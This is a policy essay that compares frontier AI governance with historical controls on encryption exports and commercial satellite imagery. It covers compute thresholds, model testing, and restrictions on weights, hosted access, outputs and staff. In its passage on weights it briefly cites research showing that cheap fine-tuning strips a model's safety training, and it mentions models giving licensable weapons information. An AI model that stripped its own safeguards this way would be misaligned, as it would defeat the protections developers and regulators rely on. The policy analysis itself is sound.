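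Tests have weaknesses too. They come after the developer has paid for and built the model. The score depends on how hard the testers try, which tools they give the model, and whether they switch off its safeguards. The same model could also pass or fail depending on how much run-time computing they allow. Poor testing can make a dangerous model look safe, and a developer with a lot to lose has little reason to test thoroughly.

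Researchers disagree about what role training compute should still play. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that no other measure is as easy to calculate before a model exists. Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and would base decisions about restrictions on other evidence.

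Using a threshold to choose which models to test fits the supercomputer record better than using a fixed threshold to decide which to restrict. Officials can set the testing threshold low, because a model caught by mistake needs only a test. They would still miss a model that a developer distilled from a stronger one with little compute, so they need another trigger for testing, such as a duty to test any model that matches the performance of one already restricted.

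Goodman and his co-authors thought a review every twelve months would be enough for computers. But open-weight models are only four to seven months behind frontier models at hacking, so a yearly review could leave a restriction in force for half a year after it had stopped denying anyone the capability. Officials would do better to repeat the tests each time a stronger open-weight model comes out.

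## Choose what to control: machines, code, knowledge or access

Officials can count and inspect supercomputers. Software is harder to restrict because anyone with a copy can make another for free and send it abroad over a telephone line. The American government faced this problem in the 1990s with encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Some of an AI company's assets are as easy to copy as software, and others are as hard to move as a supercomputer, so officials have to decide which ones to restrict.

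### Encryption on the munitions list

Until the 1970s, American cryptography was largely the business of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. The State Department controlled encryption exports as munitions, and until 1983 every export needed an individual licence. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) says officials used the controls to delay the spread of strong encryption and to learn what companies were building, since a company had to show them its product before exporting it.

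The list a product was on mattered a good deal. For dual-use goods, the Commerce Department had to consider foreign availability, decide within 120 days and accept review by a judge. The State Department had none of these duties for munitions.

Software companies wanted to sell the same products everywhere. In 1992 their trade association reached an agreement with the government that moved mass-market software to the Commerce Department's lighter export rules if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Public keys, the longer keys that two computers use to agree on a shared secret, could be up to 512 bits. Banks could buy stronger encryption for their transactions. The committee looked for an analysis behind the 40-bit limit, found none, and thought the number was probably a political compromise.

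### The arithmetic of key length

A key is a string of zeros and ones, so a key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values. Someone without the key can try them all in a brute-force search. Each added bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values and a 56-bit key about 72,000 trillion, so searching for the longer key takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as long.

In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers to break a message that Netscape's export-grade browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. It took eight days. The following January a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same with one $83,000 graphics computer, which tested 830,000 keys a second.

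Companies that wanted something better mostly used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher that had been the federal standard since 1977. American officials claimed that breaking one DES message would take months and a multimillion-dollar network of computers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, disproved this in July 1998 by building a machine from custom chips for less than $250,000. The machine tested 88 billion keys a second and found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. It cost about three times as much as the student's computer and was roughly 100,000 times as fast.

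At that speed, a search through every possible key would take:

| Key length | Where it was used or proposed | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Export versions of mass-market software | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | DES | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | A 1995 proposal for software whose keys officials could obtain | 6.6 years |
| 80 bits | The Clipper chip, a government design for telephones | 435,000 years |
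| 128 bits | Netscape's browser for American customers | about 10^20 years |

EFF was a little lucky to find the key after trying a quarter of the possible keys, since a search tries half of them on average. Six months later, EFF combined the machine with nearly 100,000 personal computers and found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, according to its *Cracking DES*.

No limit on key length kept messages readable for one government and nobody else. A longer key adds almost no work for its user, but each extra bit doubles the work of an eavesdropper. A limit low enough for the NSA to read messages routinely also allowed a student to read one in 1996, and by 1998 anyone with a quarter of a million dollars could read one in seconds.

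### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration tried to avoid this problem by allowing strong encryption while keeping a way to decrypt it. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two federal agencies would each hold half of the information needed to recover a chip's key, and would release it to investigators with legal authority.

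The cipher inside the chip was secret, so outsiders couldn't test it properly. The government also couldn't issue it as software, because a skilled programmer would have taken the program apart and found the cipher. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T, showed that users could keep the strong encryption while defeating the government's access to it. The telephones sold badly, and foreign customers had little reason to buy one when the US government held the key.

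The idea lasted longer than the chip. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, until 1998 the administration supported encryption above 56 bits only if a "key recovery agent" held a spare key that officials could demand. The policy damaged the reputation of American products in general. An advisory panel to the Commerce Secretary reported in 1998 that foreign governments and security companies often told customers that all American encryption had a back door.

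### Zimmermann, Bernstein and the question of speech

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let ordinary people encrypt their email with 128-bit keys. Somebody put it on the internet, and people abroad soon had copies. Federal investigators spent about three years looking into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

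It was unclear what he would have been guilty of. The National Research Council's committee found no formal document stating whether a person exported a program by putting it on an American website or only when a foreigner downloaded it. It did find a 1994 letter in which the State Department accepted either of two precautions. The site's owner could admit only visitors from the United States and Canada, or change the file's name every few minutes and display the current name beside a notice restricting its use to those countries.

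Oddly, the controls were looser for printed code than for the same code in electronic form. In 1994 officials ruled that a cryptography textbook containing complete programs could be exported freely, but that a diskette with the same programs needed a licence. EFF sold the design of its DES machine only as a paper book because posting it online might have been a crime. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned printed books containing PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, and used the scans to rebuild the software without breaking American law.

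Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, so in 1995 he sued, arguing that source code is speech and that the First Amendment forbids the government to require a licence to publish it. A federal judge agreed, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld her ruling by two votes to one, mainly because officials had almost unlimited discretion over licences, no firm deadline for deciding, and no proper review by a court.

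Bernstein's victory did not become a lasting precedent. The Justice Department told a U.S. Senate hearing in June 1999 that the regulations remained in force, even for Bernstein's own program. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before that happened. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not settle how far the government may restrict its export. The panel in Bernstein's case had also based its ruling on programmers' reading source code and using it to exchange ideas, and had declined to extend the ruling to all software.

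### The retreat, 1996 to 2000

In 1996 the National Research Council recommended that the government progressively relax export controls on encryption without abolishing them, and make 56-bit DES products easy to export at once. It judged 56-bit keys adequate for most commercial needs, but EFF's DES-cracking machine cast doubt on that within two years. Its conclusion that export controls can slow the spread of products but cannot contain knowledge has held up better. The 13 of its 16 committee members who had security clearances concluded that the country could debate encryption policy without the classified details.

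In November 1996, President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they submitted plans to build key recovery. But his order freed Commerce from its usual duty to consider whether similar products were available abroad, so exporters did not get the main legal advantage they had hoped for from the move.

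The government gave up the rest in stages. In September 1998 it announced that it would drop the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products and allow encryption of any strength for banks, insurers and medical facilities in most countries. In December the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had replaced CoCom, agreed to control mass-market products above 64 bits. In June 1999 William Reinsch told senators that 128-bit encryption was widely available or soon would be. He confirmed that Americans could legally import it, and guessed that the government had taken action against fewer than ten people for illegal exports.

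A U.S. rule from January 2000 let companies sell retail encryption of any key length to almost every country after one technical review. Programmers could put their source code on the internet as long as they told the government where it was. Some controls remained, and the Department of Commerce was still defending them in 2001, but most sellers no longer had to weaken their products.

### What the controls delayed

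The case for the controls is that they probably kept more ordinary messages readable to the NSA for some years by keeping strong encryption out of default settings. Most people never install a separate security program and use whatever comes with their browser or word processor, and American companies made most of those. At the 1999 hearing, Barbara McNamara, the NSA's deputy director, testified that many of the world's communications were still unencrypted and that ending the controls would speed up the use of encryption by foreign adversaries.

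The National Research Council accepted that the effect on foreign use was "nontrivial", but was unsure how much of the delay the controls had caused, since few people used encryption in the United States either. Later experience supports this doubt. Encrypted pages first exceeded half of page loads in Firefox in early 2017, seventeen years after the controls were relaxed. Website owners had other reasons to delay, including the price of certificates and a lack of interest. Major governments had their own ciphers, so the controls can't have hindered them much. Any intelligence benefit came mainly from smaller states, companies, criminals and terrorists that relied on commercial products.

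The foreign supply of encryption products grew in the meantime. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES. Americans for Computer Privacy paid for part of the study. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* describes the group as a coalition of more than 100 businesses and associations, including Intel, Microsoft and Sun Microsystems, so the study's sponsors wanted a high count.

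The count shows that a determined foreign buyer could get strong encryption, but not how many people used it. The National Research Council had examined brochures for some of the foreign products and found one whose manual allowed single-character keys. It thought American products were no safer on average. But few foreign companies had built encryption into general-purpose software, where it would have reached ordinary users.

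### What they cost at home

Industry's estimates of its losses varied widely. One survey found $160 million in known losses for 1993, while a software lobby estimated that $6–9 billion of revenue was at risk. *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (1996), a newspaper brief, reported a study sponsored by 13 large technology companies, including IBM and AT&T. The study's estimate ranged from $30 billion to $60 billion, and the upper figure was 30 percent of the computer sales expected in 2000. The study assumed that a customer who couldn't get strong encryption might buy the whole computer system from someone else.

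In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated the losses that White House encryption policy would cause over five years. *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* (Gillogly, 1998) gives the figure as at least $35 billion, and *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* (McCullagh, 1998) gives it as up to $96 billion. The study's main author called it the first systematic calculation from outside the industry. The National Research Council had been unable to determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2000 that even an accurate count of lost sales would overstate the harm to the economy, because the people and money involved can usually produce something else.

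The evidence for single companies is better. The German firm Brokat first sold German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and by 1998 it had half of the European market for internet banking software. James Lewis argues in a CEPA article that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the controls ended, after which the Americans came to dominate internet software. Brokat's growth fits the first part of his argument, but the National Research Council found in 1996 that foreign vendors had not yet filled the gap left by the controls. If the Americans recovered as completely as Lewis thinks, the commercial damage was also temporary.

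The harm to security at home is easier to show. Netscape offered Americans a boxed browser with strong encryption and a free download with weak encryption, and most took the download. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace but often didn't. The law allowed strong encryption inside the United States, but companies didn't want to support two versions. Even the FBI told the committee that export controls had quite possibly held back sales of encryption in the American market.

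This weakness outlasted the rules. A browser and a website must agree on an encryption method at the start of each connection, and engineers in the 1990s included weak export options so that every version could connect to every other. Many operators never removed them. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker who could interfere with the start of a connection might make two modern computers use one of these obsolete options. By then, breaking a 512-bit public key cost about $100 in rented computing power.

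The researchers disclosed two such flaws. When they announced FREAK in March 2015, scans showed that 9.6 percent of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable, along with 36.7 percent of all web servers with certificates that browsers trust. The NSA's own public website was among them. Logjam, announced in May, affected 8.4 percent of the top million. Many of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number, so after a single week of calculation on that number, an attacker could break each connection in about a minute.

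Nobody has shown that spies or criminals used either flaw on a large scale, and website operators share the blame for leaving old options switched on for fifteen years. But those options existed only because of the export rules. Officials had correctly identified encryption as a strategic technology, and the restriction may have worked for some years against buyers who relied on commercial software. It also partly defeated its own purpose, because it left the government's own citizens with weaker protection in the 1990s and hidden flaws long afterwards.

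### What a government can restrict in an AI system

A government can restrict the chips that train and run a model, as the United States has done with China. It can also restrict five things closer to the model.

| What the restriction covers | What it reaches | How it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole model, including use without the developer's safeguards | Theft, or publication by any developer |
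| Source code and training methods | The knowledge needed to build the next model | Papers, departing staff, independent discovery |
| Hosted access | Each customer's use, which the developer can record and stop | False identities, resellers, copies trained on the answers |
| Outputs | Particular dangerous answers | Rephrased questions, other models |
| People | Foreign staff who would see controlled material | Staff who leave, and changes of nationality |

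**Weights.** The weights matter most, because whoever has them can run the model without the developer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research in which training on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, was enough to undo a model's safety training. The same method worked on a hosted model that customers were allowed to train further, so keeping weights secret protects the safeguards only if the developer also limits this kind of training. By 2025, people could download more than two million models from Hugging Face alone.

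The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, would have been the first American control written for model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and exempted any model whose weights the developer had published. A company would therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in China, but could have published them for anyone to download without one. State Department officials had drawn a similarly odd line in the 1990s, when they let a cryptography textbook be exported freely but required a licence for a diskette containing its source code.

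The exemption can be defended on practical grounds. Requiring an export licence for something anyone can download wouldn't keep it from anyone, so a government worried about publication would have to ban publication itself. The developer might then bring a case like Bernstein's. That case would probably be weaker than his, because people don't read weights to learn what their author thinks, but no American appeals court has settled the question.

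**Source code and training methods.** Export law generally doesn't cover information that is already public, and AI researchers publish a great deal. Companies keep some methods secret, and a licence requirement could cover those. Secret methods leak mostly through people, since an engineer can remember the idea behind a better training method, as cryptographers could remember a cipher. Source code is also worth less to a rival than finished weights if the rival lacks the chips to use it.

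**Hosted access.** The law is weakest here, although a restriction could do the most. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a law firm's guide, summarises three opinions in which BIS applied rules made for shipments to cloud computing:

- In 2009 it concluded that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of the data its customers produce with it.
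- In 2011 it concluded that such a company needs no deemed-export licences for foreign technicians who can reach customers' controlled data.
- In 2014 it concluded that customers who use software online without downloading it have not received an export.

Each opinion answered one company's question about ordinary software. Read literally, though, the 2014 opinion implies that an American developer exports nothing when it lets a customer in Beijing use a model that stays on servers in Virginia.

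Under a rule BIS added in 2016, sending properly encrypted technical data to a foreign server does not count as an export until the company gives someone the means to read the data. The server must not be in a country under an American arms embargo. Companies could now use strong encryption, which the government had once treated as a weapon, to comply with export law.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would amend the 2018 export-control statute to let BIS require licences for remote use. The House approved an earlier version in 2024, but the Senate never took it up. The House passed the current bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a companion bill the previous December. In late June the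 Senate still had not acted, and the advocacy group FDD Action was urging Congress to pass the bill (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

The bill would cover foreign persons who access a controlled item remotely over a network, if the Commerce Secretary decides that their use of it could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. Its sponsors talk mainly about Chinese companies renting American chips, but the wording is probably broad enough to cover hosted models. BIS would still have to write rules specifying which items and customers need licences. The November 2026 rule on rented chips applies only to exported chips, so it doesn't cover a chatbot running in an American data centre. Whether existing law allowed the Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Anthropic's hosted models is disputed.

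**Outputs.** A model's answer can be controlled information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions. In at least one weapons category, each model produced information that an expert thought would probably need a licence. The testers didn't build anything to check whether the answers were right.

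The article argues that the developer is probably the exporter of such an answer and could be liable even if the user tricked the model. This is hard to reconcile with the 2009 opinion, which treated the customer as responsible for what he made with rented computing power. But a developer supplies much more than computing power, so a court might well decide differently. If the article is right, a company could break the law through a single reply to a foreigner, even if giving that person access to the model was not an export.

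A developer could not fully comply with such a rule. It would have to know each user's nationality and decide within seconds whether an answer was controlled or already public, a judgment that can take an expert hours. The article therefore recommends strict expectations for the most sensitive subjects and looser ones elsewhere, taking into account whether foreign models would give the same answer.

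**People.** Just Security notes that AI companies' internal models may be more capable than their public ones and have fewer safeguards, so a foreign employee using one could receive controlled information, which would be a deemed export. Defence contractors and universities already manage similar risks with access logs, staff screening and training. But the deemed-export rule depends on nationality and immigration status, which are poor predictors of who will leak secrets. A strict version would also drive away foreign researchers that American laboratories depend on.

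### Where the encryption comparison holds

Frontier AI most resembles encryption when its weights and code are published. An open-weight model crosses borders as easily as PGP did, and a government that regulates one developer has no power over its foreign competitors. Companies may also respond to uncertain rules as Netscape and Microsoft did, by giving everyone the version that is easiest to license. Woodward and Rogoyski note that when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two models, the company couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched the models off for everyone.

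Frontier models cost far more to make than encryption software. One programmer wrote PGP, and by the mid-1990s enthusiasts were printing a working cipher on T-shirts to mock the export rules. A frontier model requires a large company and tens of thousands of chips. Foreign programmers could write a substitute for an American encryption program within months, but so few organisations can build a substitute for a frontier model that an official can name them and follow what they release.

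Weights are also much bigger than a cipher. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. A thief could copy that in about six hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, so size alone won't protect it. But a company can cap the data leaving the computers that hold the weights, and staff can notice a transfer that runs for hours. Neither precaution would have worked for PGP, which fitted on a floppy disk.

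Hosting makes the largest difference. People ran encryption software on their own computers, so once a program left the country, the government could not see or stop its use. The developer of a hosted model sees what its customers ask and can close their accounts. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign of 2025 because the attackers were using its service. If they had downloaded the weights instead, nobody outside the group might have known how the attackers worked.

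Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that secrecy about weights is futile because attackers can copy a model by questioning it. They are partly right, since distillation does transfer abilities. But the copy is usually weaker than the original, and the developer can watch for customers who send suspiciously many questions. Published attempts to extract the weights of large commercial models this way have recovered only small parts of them.

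Restricting hosted access to a closed model can be more precise than any of the encryption controls were, provided that the weights stay secret and no comparable model is free to download. The Commerce Department's requirements for foreign customers don't restrict someone who has stolen the weights.

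## Restrict some uses instead of all sales

A company that photographs the earth from orbit keeps its satellites and sells the pictures, much as the developer of a hosted model keeps the model and sells its output. A government worried about the pictures can limit how sharp they are, how soon customers get them, which places they show and who may buy them, without banning all sales. American officials have tried all four limits since the 1990s. In 2026 they mostly just asked companies to withhold pictures.

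### Licences for private satellites

Before the 1990s, the American government kept its sharpest satellite images to itself, refused to export imaging satellites, and did little to encourage private companies to operate their own. In the *Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992*, the U.S. Congress set up the licensing system that still applies. Under the U.S. Code's *Conditions for operation*, anyone subject to American jurisdiction needs a licence to operate a private imaging satellite and must operate it in a way that preserves national security.

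Applications piled up while the agencies argued about terms. In March 1994 President Clinton signed a secret directive, PDD-23, which is now public as The White House's *US Policy on Foreign Access to Remote Sensing Space Capabilities* (1994). His adviser Samuel Berger explained in a covering memo that Russia, France, China and Japan already had space industries and that several more countries were on their way, so the government found it harder to justify withholding the technology. The Commerce Department expected a market of $5 billion to $15 billion by the turn of the century. Under the directive, officials would look favourably on any satellite whose pictures were no better than those already on the world market or planned for it. In return, an operator had to:

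- keep a record of everything it had pointed the satellite at in the past year, and let the government see it
- get approval before changing how the satellite worked
- send its pictures to the ground in a format the government could use in a crisis
- notify the government before making a significant agreement with a new foreign customer
- limit the collection or distribution of images when the Commerce Secretary ordered it to.

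The power to order a limit became known as shutter control. The test for using it was loose, since officials only had to decide that national security, international obligations or foreign policy "may be compromised". But the Defense or State Department had to make the case, only the Commerce Secretary could give the order, and cabinet members who disagreed could appeal to the President. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Commerce Department agency that issues the licences, wrote these rules into detailed regulations in 2000. NOAA said they were meant to help the industry grow while preserving essential security interests.

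### Buying every picture of Afghanistan

In September 1999 the American company Space Imaging launched Ikonos, the first commercial satellite that could show details one metre across. When the United States began bombing Afghanistan two years later, the Pentagon could have used shutter control but bought the pictures instead. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026), Ikonos was then the only commercial satellite able to photograph the country in such detail, and the Pentagon bought all its available time over Afghanistan. The deal cost about $1.9 million a month and lasted about two months.

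Critics called this "chequebook shutter control", because newspapers and aid groups could no longer buy current pictures of the war. The military did want the images for its own maps, so censorship wasn't the only purpose. The purchase probably denied the enemy little, since the Taliban had little ability to use satellite pictures to attack American forces. The method also depended on having only one supplier. A competitor launched a sharper satellite, QuickBird, in the same month the bombing started, and from then on a buyer would have needed contracts with both companies.

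### Limits on sharpness

Engineers measure the sharpness of a satellite image by the width of ground that one pixel covers. A car about 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide fills roughly two pixels in a two-metre image, eight in a one-metre image and 32 in a half-metre image. An analyst can see that something is there in the two-metre image, and can probably tell a car from a lorry in the half-metre image.

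For years, American companies could not sell satellite images with a resolution finer than half a metre to anyone but the US government. In about 2000, officials also made companies wait 24 hours before releasing their sharpest images, long enough for a tank column to move. In June 2014, the Commerce Department relaxed the resolution limit after a request from DigitalGlobe, then the main American operator. The company could sell 25-centimetre images starting six months after its next satellite entered service. At that resolution, a car covers about 130 pixels.

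In 1996 Congress passed the Kyl-Bingaman amendment, which set a separate limit for Israel. It allows licences for images of Israel only if they are no more detailed than what is "available from commercial sources", which in practice means foreign sources. The limit had been two metres since 1998, according to a briefing for NOAA's advisory committee (Brothers, 2020). Officials had to recognise that more detailed images were available before the limit could change. Half-metre images from French satellites were on sale by 2012, but the American limit stayed at two metres until 2020.

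The change came partly because archaeologists campaigned for it. In *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant*, Fradley (2020) describes how he and a colleague pressed the government to reform the rule, which had hampered their work on sites in the region. In July 2020 the Department of Commerce moved the limit to 0.4 metres because foreign companies were already selling such images "readily and consistently" (*Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery*, 2020). Matt Korda, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, told NPR that no such restriction covers even the United States (Michigan Public, 2023). The limit overreached for years because it also covered the Palestinian territories, and buyers who wanted sharper images for hostile purposes could get them from France.

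### The rule of 2020

In 2020 the Commerce Department applied the same idea to all licences, so officials can now order a temporary halt only for systems that have no foreign equivalent. According to CJR, any halt must cover the "smallest area" and last for "the shortest period necessary".

The department could still attach extra conditions to a satellite that had no equal anywhere. These lapsed after a year unless officials renewed them, and they normally couldn't last more than three years. In August 2023, three years after the rule took effect, NOAA removed 39 such conditions, including limits on how sharp radar images could be. Payload's *Limits on Collecting Satellite Imagery Over Israel Continue* reported that the change ended the resolution restrictions, except for Israel. Umbra, a Californian company, soon offered 16-centimetre radar images.

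By the end of 2023, American companies could sell images of almost anything they could photograph, and the government's formal power to stop them was narrower than at any time since 1994.

### Ukraine in 2025 and Iran in 2026

The government can also cut people off without a licence condition. In March 2025, when President Trump paused intelligence and aid to Ukraine, the government temporarily suspended Ukrainians' access to an online service it used to share unclassified images it had bought from American companies.

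A year later it went much further. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and within days journalists were using commercial satellite images to show damage to American bases that the Pentagon hadn't yet described. The journalists also used them to show that an American strike had probably hit an Iranian school, killing 175 people. Many of the images came from Planet Labs, a San Francisco company whose roughly 200 satellites photograph most of the world's land every day. On 6 March Planet announced a four-day hold on new images of the Gulf. Five days later it extended the hold to two weeks and added Iran.

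On 4 April, Planet Labs told its customers that the US government had asked all satellite companies to withhold images of the Iran war indefinitely, and that Planet would comply, starting with pictures taken on 9 March (Shakil 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). It would release some images case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest. Vantor, formerly Maxar and before that DigitalGlobe, said nobody in government had contacted it. It was already limiting who could order or buy pictures of places where American forces were operating.

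In early July, Planet restored access to about 250,000 of the withheld pictures, according to *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026), an article on an Israeli news site. American attacks on Iran resumed on 7 July, and by November restrictions were in force again. Euronews reported in *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) that the restrictions extended to Gaza and southern Lebanon, where people use the pictures to assess harm to civilians.

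Washington also asked the European Union to delay the release of images from its Copernicus satellites, which the EU gives away. According to Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026), the request came on 26 May, and on 13 July the EU decided to delay pictures of the Gulf by 24 hours. The EU withdrew that decision two weeks after publishing it and declared it void. But in late October the investigative group Bellingcat found that Copernicus pictures of Gaza City, the Israeli coast and part of the West Bank had been coming out more than a day late since March. A week later, a spokeswoman admitted to "restrictive measures" but would not say which places they covered, according to Noovo Info's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026).

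### Whether the blackout protected anyone

A short delay has a clear military purpose. Aircraft, ships and troops move, so pictures of them are much less useful to an attacker after a few days. Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation at the James Martin Center, told CJR that two weeks would solve the targeting problem and doubted that an indefinite hold added anything. He suspected that officials wanted to avoid embarrassment. A better argument for the longer hold is that an attacker also wants to know what his last missiles hit. Pictures of a damaged radar site can help him decide whether to fire again, and they stay useful until somebody repairs it.

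But Iran could get such pictures elsewhere. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company. Iranian media published their own satellite pictures of damaged American bases. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that the Washington Post located 128 of the pictures and checked 109 against Copernicus images. The newspaper counted at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 sites. In May the United States sanctioned three Chinese companies for supplying Iran with satellite imagery. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *Chinese sources gave satelite imagery to Iran for strikes on US bases* that Iran had obtained pictures of American bases from Chinese sources before a strike that killed three US servicemen.

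The blackout may still have been useful. No other commercial company photographs the whole region as often as Planet, and a state that relies on Chinese pictures gets only what its Chinese suppliers choose to sell. Iran might have hit more targets with a Planet subscription as well, but the images it had were good enough to hit many. When the House Intelligence Committee asked for a plan to regulate the whole industry, Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily supply pictures of the same places, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026).

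People who check government claims lost the most. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent checking matters most in the 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people still dispute what happened. Even the two-week delay that Lair would accept covers that whole period. Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, adds that the restrictions make it harder to investigate possible war crimes, monitor Iran's nuclear programme and assess the needs of refugees.

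### Why officials never gave the order

According to CJR, the government has never formally used shutter control in more than thirty years, which included several wars. One possible reason is that officials doubted an order would survive a First Amendment challenge, though this is difficult to show from outside. American courts almost never allow the government to stop publication in advance, and in the 1990s news organisations argued that a test as loose as "may be compromised" would not survive a lawsuit. CJR disagrees, arguing that the First Amendment largely doesn't apply to an order given to a licensed satellite company rather than a newspaper. No court has decided the question, because there has been no order to challenge.

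The existence of foreign images can't explain the 2001 case, when Ikonos had no commercial equal, but it fits the 2026 case much better. Foreign companies sell pictures as sharp as Planet's, so the 2020 rule may not have allowed an order at all. To justify one, government lawyers would have had to argue that Planet's system had no equal, perhaps by pointing to its daily coverage.

Asking was easier. Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who uses satellite images to monitor wars, says companies listen because the American government is their biggest customer. *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026) makes this case at length. The explanation fits all the episodes. In 2001 officials paid directly to keep images from the public, and in 2026 they were already paying the companies for other things. A request also doesn't require cabinet secretaries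 to agree or anyone to show that it covers the smallest area for the shortest time. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told CJR that similar limits had been routine for years and that the difference in 2026 was that the public knew.

The careful wording of the 2020 rule did little good when it was needed, because it constrained only formal orders and the government didn't issue one. The informal restriction covered more and lasted longer than a formal order lawfully could have, and the companies' customers had nothing to appeal.

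### What thirty years of partial limits achieved

A total ban on commercial satellite imagery would have left the market to France and Russia. Under the partial limits, an American industry grew, and Planet and Vantor are now among its best-known companies. *Eyes Wide Open*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, advises the US government to keep the rules that let these companies sell the best images in the world.

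Licences were only part of the reason for this growth. The first one-metre satellite reached orbit only a few months before the date by which the Commerce Department had forecast billions in sales, so the market fell far short. In April 2003 President Bush replaced PDD-23 with a new policy, summarised in the White House's *U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing Policy* (2003), that also covered the government's own use of commercial satellites. The Pentagon's mapping agency then signed contracts of about $500 million each with two companies. Much of the industry depended on that money, which is also why a request from Washington carries so much weight.

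Radar is the main evidence that the limits drove business abroad. A radar satellite sends out its own pulses, so it can see at night and through cloud, which makes it valuable to armies. In 1998 NOAA licensed an American company to build one with one-metre resolution. The company could sell images that sharp only to the US government and had to blur them to five metres for everyone else. The satellite never launched. German and Italian radar satellites with one-metre resolution were launched in 2007, and their images were sold worldwide. Iceye, a Finnish company, launched its first small radar satellite in January 2018. Capella launched the first from an American start-up at the end of that year.

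The order of events fits the claim that the limits set the United States back a decade in radar. But the German and Italian satellites had government funding, and an American company without a large government contract might have failed even without the limits. Having to sell blurred images probably made it harder to raise money, but nobody has measured how much harder. The United States has since partly caught up, and Umbra now sells some of the sharpest radar images on the market.

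The blackout may do more lasting damage than the sharpness limits did. After the Ukrainian cut-off, Vantor noticed more interest from governments in owning satellites. European companies took orders from American firms' customers in 2026, and one executive told SpaceNews, in *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap*, that the sudden cut had been "a shock for everybody". The United Arab Emirates built five radar satellites with the Finnish company Iceye that can see details of 25 centimetres. Kelevitch is sceptical of such independence, since Finnish export law has replaced American shutter control, but a Finnish company still got the business.

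The limits therefore worked best when they restricted a quality that nobody else could sell and officials lifted them once others could sell it. They worked badly when officials were slow to notice that others could, as with Israel, or ignored foreign supply, as with Iran.

### Five ways to limit a product and their equivalents in AI

Officials and companies used five methods on satellite images, and most have a counterpart in how developers now release frontier models.

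| Method | Satellite images | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 24 hours in early licences, 14 days at Planet in March 2026 | Early government access before public release |
| Coarser product | Half-metre images for the public, sharper ones for the government | Filters that refuse dangerous requests |
| Approved customers | Vantor's controls on who may order pictures of a war zone | Release first to vetted defenders |
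| Purchase | Exclusive rights to pictures of Afghanistan | None so far |
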